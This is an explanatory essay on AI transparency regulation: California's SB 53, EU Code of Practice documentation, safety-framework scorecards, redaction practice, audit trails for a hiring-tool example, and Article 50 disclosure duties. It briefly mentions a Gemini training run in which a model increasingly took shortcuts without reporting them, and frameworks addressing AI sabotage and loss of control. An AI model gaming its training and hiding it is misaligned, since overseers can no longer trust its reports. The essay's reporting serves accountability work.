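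The three laws are so similar that one carefully written framework could probably satisfy all of them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models in those states as everywhere else. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes published safety frameworks as an emerging consensus and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that follow the same pattern.

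The European Union has different rules on who sees the framework. Developers of general-purpose models can follow its voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to METR, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter on safety and security, while Meta declined and must show compliance another way. Signatories must explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and they must cover harmful manipulation, which is not among the risks in the American laws. They give the full framework to the European Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

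Californians can therefore read a framework that may contain very little, while the AI Office receives a fuller one that most Europeans will never see. The European approach makes it easier for companies to be frank, but it relies heavily on one office having enough skilled staff to read what it receives, because outside researchers cannot point out weaknesses in a document they don't have.

### Anthropic's framework

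Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic says the framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. It sorts models into tiers by their capabilities in each area and describes how the company approaches safeguards, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

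The older Responsible Scaling Policy remains in place as a voluntary policy. Anthropic says it reflects the company's view of what best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. Stelling and colleagues had to choose between the two documents when they assessed Anthropic, and chose the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive.

The document Anthropic wrote to satisfy the law is less complete than the one it wrote for itself. A company that can be fined for breaking the promises in a document has an incentive to put fewer promises in it. Anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to a particular commitment first needs to know which document contains it.

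The law still partly covers the voluntary policy. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. If Anthropic claimed in its voluntary policy to be running a test that it had abandoned, the false claim could violate the law, though abandoning the test probably would not.

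### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a group that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored each of the twelve frameworks published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company defines the greatest risk it is willing to accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

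Researchers scored each criterion from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for the highest possible standard. A partial answer with few details received 25 per cent. Phrases like "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, another scored the fourth, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. The four groups count equally, so Anthropic's overall 34 per cent is the average of its four group scores.

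| Company | Overall score (%) | Governance | Limiting risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 49 | 41 | 26 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 35 | 38 | 32 | 28 |
| G42 | 24 | 38 | 24 | 17 | 18 |
| Meta | 21 | 15 | 20 | 23 | 27 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 12 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 25 | 28 | 7 | 13 |
| Amazon | 18 | 21 | 23 | 11 | 16 |
| xAI | 16 | 16 | 5 | 22 | 21 |
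| NVIDIA | 16 | 23 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Magic | 11 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Naver | 10 | 18 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Cohere | 8 | 7 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Stelling and colleagues scored only what each framework promises, not how safe each company is. A careful company that writes little could therefore score lower than a careless one that writes well. A promise to set a danger threshold earns credit even if the threshold is far too high. They also chose a benchmark that no AI company was likely to meet, to measure how far AI companies lag behind industries that have had decades to learn.

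The ranking depends on this choice of what to measure. Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind here, but Google DeepMind scored 20 per cent and Meta 5 on AI Lab Watch, another scorecard that also covers areas such as research and model cards. G42's third place needs particular caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The study discloses this, but a framework its assessors helped write is likely to contain what they look for.

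Comparing the companies with each other is more useful than comparing them with the nuclear industry. A company that copied the best answer any of the twelve gave on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18. The gap is widest in governance, where the best answers combined would score 75 per cent and the median is 20. Companies could appoint a senior executive responsible for risk without any scientific breakthrough, yet only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

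On other criteria, no company offered much to copy. None scored above 10 per cent on looking for dangers nobody has yet thought of, and none reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most referred to "severe" or "acceptable" risk without giving measurable conditions. This matters for SB 53 because the law requires companies to describe how they set thresholds, but not to state the level of risk those thresholds are meant to keep them below.

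Some of the best passages are simple. Meta described concrete scenarios, including one in which a model breaks into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help, and listed the abilities each would require. Cohere scored lowest overall, but it explained why it left out radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI, saying that studies of these dangers used immature methods. Because Cohere stated its reason, readers can challenge it.

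### When a company weakens its promises

Suppose a company commits in its framework not to release any model that breaks into 10 or more of 20 test networks until certain safeguards are ready. Its new model breaks into 13, and the safeguards are months away. The company could wait, release the model anyway and risk a fine for violating its framework, or raise the limit to 15 and release the model in compliance with the new version.

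SB 53 does not prohibit raising the limit. If a company makes a "material modification" to its framework, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require the justification to be convincing, and DLA Piper (2025) points out that it does not define "material modification". A one-word change, such as from "we will pause" to "we may pause", may matter more than ten pages of new text.

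The 30 days also mean that customers could apparently be using the model for several weeks before the public learns that the limit has moved. The release report might reveal the change sooner, since it must describe the steps the company took to follow its framework and must appear by the day of release. Europe's AI Office should find out faster. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), signatories to the Code must give the Office each framework update, unredacted, within five business days of confirming it.

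Stelling and colleagues report that a draft of xAI's safety framework contained specific capability thresholds, but that the final version of August 2025, which predated SB 53 taking effect, left them out. The company's Grok 4 model, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyberattack tests. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. SB 53 would now require a release report and a framework that addresses thresholds, but xAI could still choose higher thresholds than those in its draft.

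Anthropic argues that the law ensures safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". A company can still abandon them, but it has to explain itself in public, where journalists, customers and its own staff can respond. That is a real deterrent for a company that sells itself on safety, but a much weaker one for a company whose customers don't care about it.

A company can have good reasons to revise its safety framework. A test may have become too easy to be informative, or better safeguards may justify a higher limit. But Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened commitments or made them less specific without clear justification. They warn that outsiders can't easily tell these from sensible updates unless companies keep a log of changes with reasons. The most useful entry would state whether any model now in development would have failed under the old wording, which a company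 should have no trouble disclosing if it changed a limit for purely scientific reasons.

Standards can also slip without any company changing or violating its framework. Several companies measure the risk of a new model relative to what competitors have already released. If each release may be 10 per cent riskier than the last one on the market, the accepted risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6).

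SB 53's main weakness here is that it punishes companies for breaking specific promises but not for failing to make any. Stelling and colleagues add that the law leaves unclear what counts as breaking a framework, which makes vague wording even safer for companies. California may address this. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a November 2026 state report that recommended that the government, rather than the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. If the state did so, companies could not weaken their frameworks below its minimum.

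This recommendation is not yet law. Anthropic's 2025 objection to rigid government standards, that testing methods soon go out of date, would also apply to it. A state minimum would probably work better for governance than for test scores, because the duty to name a responsible executive, or to publish changes before relying on them, does not go out of date when a new model appears.

### From model cards to release reports

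The release report grew out of the model card, which researchers at Google proposed in 2019 as a standard way for developers to describe a model to the people who would use it. A card has set sections, such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations". Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing models, adopted the format, and many developers know it from there. Anthropic and others publish longer documents, called system cards, with their major models.

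SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a "transparency report" before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must contain the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. The developer can include this information in a model card or system card.

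Large frontier developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and other steps they took to follow their framework. Smaller companies that have trained a frontier model don't have to publish any test results. Large developers have to report only on catastrophic risks, so neither group would have to tell the parent with the feverish child how often its chatbots get medicine doses wrong.

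These duties apply when a company makes a model available to others. A company that uses a powerful model only internally does not owe the public a report. Instead, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, which is understandable because they might describe weaknesses in a system that is still running. But a company may use its most capable model internally for months before release, and during that time the public learns nothing about it from SB 53.

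### What model cards leave out

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared what experts think developers should document with what they actually document. They drew up a list of 43 requirements from 26 sets of AI ethics guidelines, three documentation formats (including the original model card), three earlier studies of model cards, and ten real cards. The earlier studies had praised five of these cards, and the other five came from models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

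All ten cards included some information on the quality of the training data, the training process or the test results. None explained how the developer protected the model against outside threats or protected the privacy of people whose data it had used, although well over half of the guidelines recommended disclosing each. Six of the ten assessed the risks of using the model. Developers generally described their models' capabilities and reliability but neglected explainability, fairness and the user's autonomy.

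The sample has only ten cards, and half were chosen because somebody had already praised them, so typical cards may be worse. Most also came from developers who share their models openly, so they are a poor guide to the long system cards of companies like Google and Anthropic. The pattern is still believable, because describing who might be harmed takes extra work and makes a model look worse, so developers have less reason to do it than to publish a flattering benchmark score they have already calculated.

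Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that the format may be partly to blame, because the original design put ethical considerations at the end of the document as a vague topic. If they are right, the order and wording of a form affect what developers tell people. Developers would find it harder to write a platitude under the heading "Which groups did you test separately, and what was the result for each?" than under "Ethical considerations".

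### Documentation for business customers in Europe

A business that builds a product on someone else's model needs different information than the public does. The transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice mainly serves such businesses and the AI Office. Signatories fill in a Model Documentation Form, which covers technical details such as the training process, computing resources and energy use. They must give current documentation to businesses that integrate the model into their own AI systems, and to the AI Office when it asks for it to check compliance.

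A company that makes software for clinics might build an assistant on a general-purpose model and want to know how the developer trained the model. The developer must publish contact details for such requests and, according to Kyrychenko and colleagues, provide the documentation within 14 days. A firm that only added a simple interface to an unmodified model might not be entitled to the documentation, since Kyrychenko and colleagues do not count that as integration.

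Developers must keep every earlier version of the documentation for ten years after placing the model on the market. If a patient were harmed a few years after a model's release and the clinic's supplier said that nobody had warned it about a limitation, an investigator could check that claim against the version the developer was sending out at the time. The Code also requires developers to protect the documents against unwanted changes, without which the comparison would prove little.

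Under the chapter, a developer may publish all, part or none of its documentation. Only the training-data summary has to be public. The AI Act exempts most open-source models from the documentation duties, unless they pose a systemic risk.

Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories send the AI Office a report before they put one of the most capable models on the market. In it, they describe the model's architecture, capabilities and safeguards, and justify why the remaining risks are acceptable. SB 53 requires large developers to report the results of their assessments, but not to argue that the results are good enough. The argument is often more revealing than the results, because it commits the company to reasoning that specialists can challenge.

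### An informative test result and an empty one

A company could meet SB 53's extra requirements for large developers with four sentences that readers have no way to check. It could write that it assessed the model under its framework, that the risk was acceptable, that it consulted outside evaluators, and that it took other appropriate steps.

Google's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon contains a much better example, the training run in which a model increasingly took shortcuts without mentioning them. Google gave figures from before and after and compared the run with a similar one, so readers who disagree with its interpretation can use the numbers to argue against it. Writing only that Google "monitors model reasoning for signs of reward hacking" would also have been accurate, but a company that had never made the comparison could have written the same thing.

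For tests of dangerous abilities, the most important comparison is with the limit in the framework. Suppose that the model in the earlier example broke into only 7 of the 20 test networks. An informative report would give that result, the limit of 10, the previous model's result and perhaps a human expert's, rather than just stating that "the model remains below our threshold for cyber risk". It would also state whether the testers used a version of the model without its usual refusals. A model that refuses to hack may still be able to, so a test of the public version may measure only whether it refuses.

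From those figures, which the empty version leaves out, a reader can also work out how uncertain the result is. Seven out of 20 is 35 per cent, but with so few networks the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 15 to 59 per cent, which includes the company's limit of 10 out of 20, or 50 per cent. The model stayed below the limit in this test, but the company has not shown that it would do so on a different set of 20 networks.

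Perfect scores also need to be reported with their uncertainty. Refusing all 50 dangerous requests in a test doesn't show that a model's safeguards are fully effective, because a model that fails 5.8 per cent of the time still has a 5 per cent chance of refusing all 50 (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). If people sent that model 100,000 such requests a month, it could answer 5,800 of them. With a perfect score on 3,000 requests, the same calculation would lower the plausible failure rate to 0.1 per cent, or 100 answers a month.

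The report should also state how long evaluators had to test the model. METR notes that the EU Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days with a model before release. A finding of no serious problems is much weaker evidence after three days of testing than after a month, because skilled attackers can take as long as they like.

### Redacting without misleading

Some test results would be dangerous to publish in full. SB 53 lets a company redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. The Illinois bill has the same rule.

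The listed grounds for removing information do not include embarrassment. A company can remove the details of an attack its model carried out, but it would struggle to justify removing the fact that the attack succeeded.

Say that in five of the seven networks the model exploited the same flaw in a widely used commercial product, and that the manufacturer has not yet fixed it. Publishing the product's name would help criminals. The company could deal with this in several ways:

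| Approach | What the company publishes | What readers can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving it out silently | "The model remains below our threshold for cyber risk." | Nothing, including that anything is missing |
| Redacting everything | "The model broke into (redacted) using (redacted)." | That the company is hiding something, but not whether it is serious |
| Redacting narrowly | "The model broke into 7 of 20 networks. In five, it used the same unfixed flaw in a widely used product. (Removed: the product's name and a two-sentence description of the flaw. Reason: public safety, until the manufacturer releases a fix.)" | How capable the model is, what kind of detail is missing, and when to ask for it |

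A narrow redaction removes only what an attacker could use. It leaves the result in place and gives the length of the missing passage, so readers know how much was removed. The law doesn't require a company to give the length or an end date for the redaction, but providing both takes almost no effort. An end date is especially useful for software flaws, which stop being secret once there is a fix, while details of how to make a biological weapon would have to stay out permanently.

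Trade secrets are the reason for redaction most open to abuse, because the company itself decides what it must withhold to protect its interests. A good justification would name the type of secret, such as a method for filtering training data, and state whether the missing material affects the conclusion about risk. If the company wrote only "removed for commercial reasons", readers couldn't tell whether it had removed a filtering method or the results of a failed test.

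SB 53's redaction rule also has a gap. It applies when a company removes something from a document it publishes, but a release report need only summarize the risk assessments. A company that leaves the five networks out of its summary has arguably redacted nothing, so it would not have to explain the omission. The ban on misleading statements would cover the worst cases. For the rest, a company could list the tests it ran and mark the ones whose results it has shortened or withheld.

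## Keeping records so that outcomes can be traced

A release report describes a model as it was on the day it came out. It can't explain why a hiring tool rejected a particular applicant eight months later, because the tool's maker may have changed the model, its instructions or both since then. To trace the rejection, an investigator needs records that people and software made as the tool was changed and used, and a way to connect those records.

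### A faulty update to a hiring tool

Suppose an employer screens job applications with a vendor's software tool, which uses a language model from a third company. The tool screens 200 applications a day for ten days. Before screening starts on day seven, the vendor rewrites the instructions it gives the model, which causes the model to wrongly treat any gap in employment as a lack of experience. At the end of day ten, a recruiter notices that the tool has rejected several strong candidates who had taken parental leave.

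If the employer has version records, it can see that the faulty version handled days seven to ten, so it has to review 4 × 200 = 800 applications. Without the records, nobody can tell which decisions came from the faulty version, so the employer has to review all 2,000. At ten minutes per application, that is about 333 hours of work instead of 133.

More detailed records could narrow the review further. Vendors often test an update on a fraction of cases first. If the new version handled only a quarter of the 800 applications, reviewers could identify those 200 from a log that records the version used for each application, but not from one that records only the date of the update.

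The employer can stop its review at 800 only if the update caused the fault. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* acknowledges that such records establish the order of events but not their causes. Rejections might have risen on day seven because a new advertisement attracted weaker candidates, for example. To test whether the update was the cause, the vendor could run the old and new versions on the same applications, several times each because a language model can answer the same question differently. If the versions disagree mainly about people with employment gaps, the update very likely caused the fault. If the old version makes the same mistake, the review has to go back to day one.

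### What to record, and who holds it

| Record | What it would show about a rejection | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Data source and version | Which past applications the vendor used to adapt and test the tool, and where it got them | Vendor; the model company for the original training data |
| Model version | Which release of the language model read the application | Model company and vendor |
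| Settings | The instructions to the model, the cut-off score and any documents the tool looked up | Vendor; employer, if it chooses the cut-off |
| Approvals | Who allowed the update, on what evidence and with what conditions | Vendor; employer for the decision to use the tool |
| Inputs and outputs | The application as the tool received it, and the score it gave | Vendor or employer, depending on whose computers run the tool |
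| Human interventions | Whether a recruiter read the application or changed the result | Employer |
| Later changes | The update on day seven, its reversal and any corrected decisions | Vendor and employer |

These records are useful together only if they share identifiers. If the employer's log lists the tool as "Screening Assistant" and the vendor's log lists it as "build 4471", somebody has to work out that both entries refer to the same tool, perhaps from old emails.

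Records of human intervention need particular care, because a log may show that a recruiter clicked "confirm" on every rejection without showing whether the recruiter read any of the applications. *Audit Trails* gives a similar example, in which a hospital investigating an AI system that drafts doctors' notes would want to know how often doctors accepted a draft with almost no edits. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are insufficient because many serious failures come from breakdowns in how people delegate work to AI and oversee it.

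### Following data from one firm to another

No single firm in the hiring case holds all seven records. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) addresses this problem by proposing to record the path of data into and out of a decision across every organisation involved. (This differs from provenance marks on AI-generated content, which show where a picture or text came from.) People usually lose sight of data once it leaves their organisation. One faulty sensor could disrupt several connected systems, and the firm that suffers the damage may not know that the sensor exists.

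Decision provenance also involves tracking the consequences of a decision. Suppose the employer passes its scores to a recruitment agency, which uses them to choose whom to contact about other jobs. If the employer corrects the 800 results only in its own files, the agency will keep using the wrong ones. With a record of where each score went, the employer would know whom to warn.

Singh and colleagues describe two ways to collect such records. Programmers can build recording into each application, but it will capture only what they thought to include. Alternatively, the underlying computer system can record every flow of data, which misses less but produces an enormous amount of material. Neither method captures a person's reasons, so somebody has to write those down.

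Firms also have mixed incentives, because a good record may either prove that they were at fault or clear them. In the hiring case, the model company would benefit from a record showing that it changed nothing on day seven.

Many firms will refuse to share their raw logs, which may contain trade secrets or personal data. *Audit Trails* suggests that they publish signed pointers instead. Each pointer identifies an entry in the firm's private log and gives a few harmless facts, such as the model version, and a digital fingerprint of the relevant file. The firm could not later substitute a different file unnoticed, because the fingerprint would no longer match. An auditor would still need a contract or law that grants the right to see the original.

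The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. If a company turns another firm's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original firm must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. The original firm can easily avoid these duties by clearly stating, for instance in a contract, that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

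### An audit trail for language models

Companies often have much of the necessary information already, but it is scattered across test software, settings files and email threads. *Audit Trails*, by three computer scientists at Brown University, proposes putting it into one chronological log. Software would add entries automatically when training starts, a test finishes or a setting changes. People would add three kinds of entry:

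- approvals, for example to use a dataset or release an update
- waivers, which let a project skip a normal check under stated conditions
- attestations, such as a statement that the company had a licence for its data

Each of these entries names the person responsible and gives a reason, the scope of the decision and the supporting documents. A regulator or industry body could add rules for particular uses, such as requiring an approval in the log before any high-risk system goes live.

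The log also makes tampering easier to detect. Each entry includes a fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the fingerprint of the entry before it. Suppose the new instructions went live on day seven, and an employee later changes the date in the vendor's log to day nine to make the fault look smaller. The altered entry no longer matches its fingerprint, and if the employee recalculates that fingerprint, it no longer matches the one used to calculate the next entry's fingerprint.

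An insider who controls the whole log could still change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, or delete the newest entries and leave a shorter chain whose fingerprints still match. The vendor can make both much harder by sending the latest fingerprint to an outside timestamping service every day, an option that *Audit Trails* includes. Fingerprints cannot show whether an entry was true when someone wrote it.

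The Brown researchers also built a small open-source program to show that companies could add such a log to common AI software with few changes. They have not yet tested whether auditors find the records useful or whether keeping them changes how companies behave.

### The EU's logging duties and their new dates

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The amending regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems beyond the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that this group includes AI used in employment. The date is 2 August 2028 for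 AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Some systems will remain exempt from the duties for longer. If a vendor lawfully sells at least one copy of a hiring tool before the December 2027 date, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless the model's design changes significantly. The regulation's recital on this exemption gives no examples of a significant change, so it is unclear whether rewriting a model's instructions would count.

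The text of the duty, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, is fairly general. Logs must record events that help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and monitor it in use. Only systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, have a list of minimum contents:

- when each use began and ended
- the database that the system searched
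- the input that produced a match
- the people who checked the result

BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, gives a similar list as the minimum for all high-risk systems, but the law does not set that minimum for all of them. The maker of a hiring tool has to work out which events are relevant. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging each use of the system, giving every dataset a unique identifier, and numbering each training run so that engineers can reconstruct how they produced a model. A cautious vendor would also record the tool's full version with every decision, although Article 12 does not expressly require this for hiring tools.

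According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection laws, provide otherwise. BAUER GROUP gives the same minimum for deployers. If a job applicant learns of a fault in a hiring system in the seventh month, the provider and the deployer might both have lawfully deleted the logs.

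### AI agents with many tools and accounts

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task, often over many steps. Suppose the vendor replaces the screening tool with an agent that reads applications, looks candidates up online, updates the employer's personnel database and sends rejections from the recruitment team's mailbox. Records of its work are now spread across several logs. If recruiters use the same mailbox, the mail log shows which account sent a rejection but not whether a person or the agent sent it.

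To trace the rejection, the employer would need to give the agent its own account in each system and attach one task number to everything it does for a given application. The log should also show who gave the agent the task, what it had permission to do, which tools it used and what they returned. If the agent hands part of the work to another agent, the task number has to go with it.

Investigators also need to know exactly which agent acted. *From Traceability to Justifiability*, an August 2026 study, points out that an agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions, tools, sources of information and settings, and that each can change while the program's code stays the same. The study examined whether the services developers use to build and run agents record this whole set-up. It graded the documentation of 47 services on four kinds of record, then repeated every grade without reference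 to the first result.

| Record kept by default | Software build and release services (20) | Model and agent services (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the software or model file | 5 | 7 |
| Approval, with name and time | 13 | 8 |
| Origin of the software, model or agent set-up | 0 | 11 |
| Fingerprint of the whole set-up | 0 | 0 |

Sixteen of the 27 model and agent services give most or all of the set-up a version number by default. A version number is useful but weaker than a fingerprint, because it can stay the same when part of the set-up changes. On one service, Vercel, a customer's routing rules can change which model answers without creating a new version of the application. A hiring log could therefore show "version 3" for all ten days even though two different models had read the applications.

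The study graded what the services say they record, not what agents did, so it can't show how often investigators fail to trace an agent's actions. It also had only one author, who used AI to do the grading. But it is good evidence that a company should not assume its supplier keeps a complete record. A supplier may also stop keeping records that it used to keep. OpenAI had scheduled the features that stored numbered versions to close on 30 November 2026, after which customers would have to keep that record themselves. Anthropic, meanwhile, was introducing such versions.

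### When a traceable release is still unjustified

The same study turns its distinction between tracing and justifying into a check on software releases. A release is justifiable if the evidence available at the time was enough to permit it, and the check can stop one that is not. The study sets four conditions:

- The software that the company tested is the software it released.
- The rest of the set-up, including the model and its instructions, is also the same, apart from differences that the company has deliberately allowed.
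- The test results come from that set-up and not an earlier one.
- Someone with the authority to approve the release did so after the evidence was available, and the approval covers what the company released.

Suppose the hiring tool's vendor ran its tests on day five, rewrote the instructions on day six and released them on day seven. A perfect log would let an investigator trace every step afterwards. Checking the four conditions would have stopped the release, because the vendor had tested only the old instructions, and the 800 applicants would never have encountered the faulty version.

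The check would not catch every fault. If the vendor had repeated its tests on the new instructions but none of the test applications showed an employment gap, the release could still have met all four conditions.

The study then examined 30 public software projects to see whether their published records support the checks the projects claim to make. Fifteen had adopted tools that link a released file to a signed record of how it was built. The published evidence confirmed the link for five and was not enough to confirm it for two. The study could not assess the other eight, mostly because they published only source code on the site examined. Their finished files may have proper records elsewhere, but an outsider would need to know where to find them.

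### Missing, false and unreadable records

The case that prompted the study involved an AI project with automatic tests that were supposed to block unsafe releases. The project approved a release using fourteen test records, all of which had a blank field where they should have identified what was tested. The only identifier left was the same for two different releases, so it couldn't show which one had been tested. An outside checking tool found the problem, and the developers fixed it within a week. A rule that rejects any test record with a blank identifier would have caught it sooner.

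People also avoid or falsify records. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 professionals who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Twenty-three said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described staff changing information in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. A log that nobody can edit would expose this if it captured both changes, but it would not expose information that was false when staff first entered it.

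Of the 58 people in the survey who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 thought the change was positive. Some reported that colleagues had become more careful. The survey relied on volunteers from an online platform, so its percentages may not hold for AI companies in general.

Even a complete and accurate log may be useless to the person who needs it. A busy AI system can generate millions of entries, and a rejected applicant can't be expected to search them. The employer could keep one set of records and use it to give the applicant a page explaining that a faulty version of the tool had assessed the application. An inspector could get every entry from the day before the update until its reversal, with the fingerprints needed to check them.

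### Privacy and storage

Storage costs vary widely. If each application takes up half a megabyte, all 2,000 take up one gigabyte, which costs almost nothing to keep. But Chappidi and colleagues cite mobile apps that generated gigabytes of audit data within minutes. A company running such a system has to summarise its logs or delete some, and may lose an entry that an investigator later needs.

Privacy is the harder problem for a hiring tool, because the most useful records are full of personal information. Applications may reveal illnesses, family circumstances and past salaries. *Audit Trails* recommends recording digital fingerprints and redacted summaries in the main log, and keeping the full text in a separate store that fewer people can open. Access to the logs should also be recorded.

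Logs can also be used to monitor the people who work with the system. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 47 per cent of respondents said that their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one described an "Orwellian feeling". A log of how long each recruiter spends on an application could show that nobody is really checking the tool's decisions, but a manager could also use it to punish slow recruiters. Recruiters would then have a reason to leave applications open without reading them, and the log would no longer be good evidence of oversight. The employer could reduce this risk by barring managers from using the log to assess individual staff.

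Deleting personal data can also make a system harder to check. Chappidi and colleagues mention a British police face recognition system that deleted the images of people it did not recognise. This protected their privacy, but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

The employer can keep some records longer than others. Version histories, test results and approvals take up little space and contain little personal information, so the employer could keep them for years. It could delete the applications much sooner and keep only each applicant's contact address and result, and the version of the tool that produced the result, for as long as data protection law allows. If someone discovered the fault after the applications were deleted, the employer could no longer reassess the 800 applications, but it could still tell those applicants what had happened and invite them to apply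 again.

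## Telling people when AI is involved

A job applicant rejected by an AI tool will rarely see the tool's logs. Ordinary people get two simpler disclosures. The first is a notice that they are dealing with AI, or that AI helped make a decision about them. The second is a provenance mark, such as a label, metadata record or watermark, that shows where a picture, recording or text came from.

### The four duties in Article 50

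Europe's main rules on both are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It sets four duties, all with exceptions for detecting and investigating crime:

| Duty | Who bears it | Other exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Inform people that they are interacting with an AI system | Developer | The fact is obvious |
| Put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated or altered audio, images, video and text, and make it detectable | Developer | Standard editing, and changes that do not substantially alter the original |
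| Inform people when a system infers their emotions, or sorts them into categories, from biometric data such as their faces | Deployer | None |
| Label deepfakes, and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility; a lighter rule for art, fiction and satire |

Here, "developer" means whoever offers a system under their own name. The developer of the hiring tool is therefore the vendor, not the company whose language model the tool uses.

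The amending regulation, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, gave developers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. It did not extend the deadline for the other three duties. Nobody has to go back and label deepfakes made before August, but AI-generated text from before then needs a label if a company publishes it later. The maximum fines are the same as for training-data summaries.

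The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain each duty with examples. They are not binding, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use them as their main reference.

The duty on emotion and biometric systems requires the least disclosure. A museum that sorts visitors into age groups by their faces could comply by putting a sign at each entrance. Under Article 50, the sign need not explain why the museum does this, and a visitor who objects can only leave.

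### A rejection email and the decision behind it

In the hiring case, the employer's AI agent sends rejections from the recruitment team's mailbox. If applicants can reply and get an answer from the agent, the vendor must design it to identify itself as AI. The European Commission adds that an agent must disclose whom it is acting for, and suggests putting an AI label at the top of the email. The email needs no notice if a recruiter properly reviews and sends it, but it is not enough that a recruiter could step in.

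The duty to tell applicants that AI scored their applications is in Article 26, among the postponed rules for high-risk systems, so it does not apply until December 2027. Article 50 doesn't cover the scoring, because it happens in the background. Until December 2027, the AI Act entitles applicants to know that software wrote the email, but not that software helped to reject them. Data protection law fills part of the gap, mainly where no human takes part in the decision. It is unfortunate that the duty about the email comes first, because applicants have a much better reason to ask for a review when AI helped make the decision than when it wrote the email.

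A notice of interaction has to come by the start of the first exchange, and people must be able to notice and understand it. The Commission lists several kinds that are not enough on their own:

- a sentence in the terms and conditions
- a vague word such as "assistant"
- a general statement that services on a website use AI
- a technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models)
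- a hidden mark that only software can read

One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where people are easily misled or may become attached to the system, such as when they seek health advice or use AI companions. The parent asking a chatbot about paracetamol should therefore see reminders as well as a notice in the greeting. The chatbot must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

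Developers can skip the notice only if there is almost no doubt that the user is dealing with AI. A coding assistant for professional programmers qualifies, but a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal does not. The Commission doesn't accept widespread awareness of chatbots as a reason to skip the notice, since knowing that chatbots exist doesn't help a person recognise one.

### Which fakes need a visible label

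A campaign consultant who uses AI to make a realistic video of a mayor announcing that a polling station has closed is a deployer and has to label the video visibly. The AI Act does not apply to a private citizen who makes the same video as a prank. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives personal deepfakes on social media as an example of exempt use, unless the maker regularly earns money from them. The developer of the software must still put a hidden mark in the video, and for many hoaxes that mark is the only disclosure the law requires.

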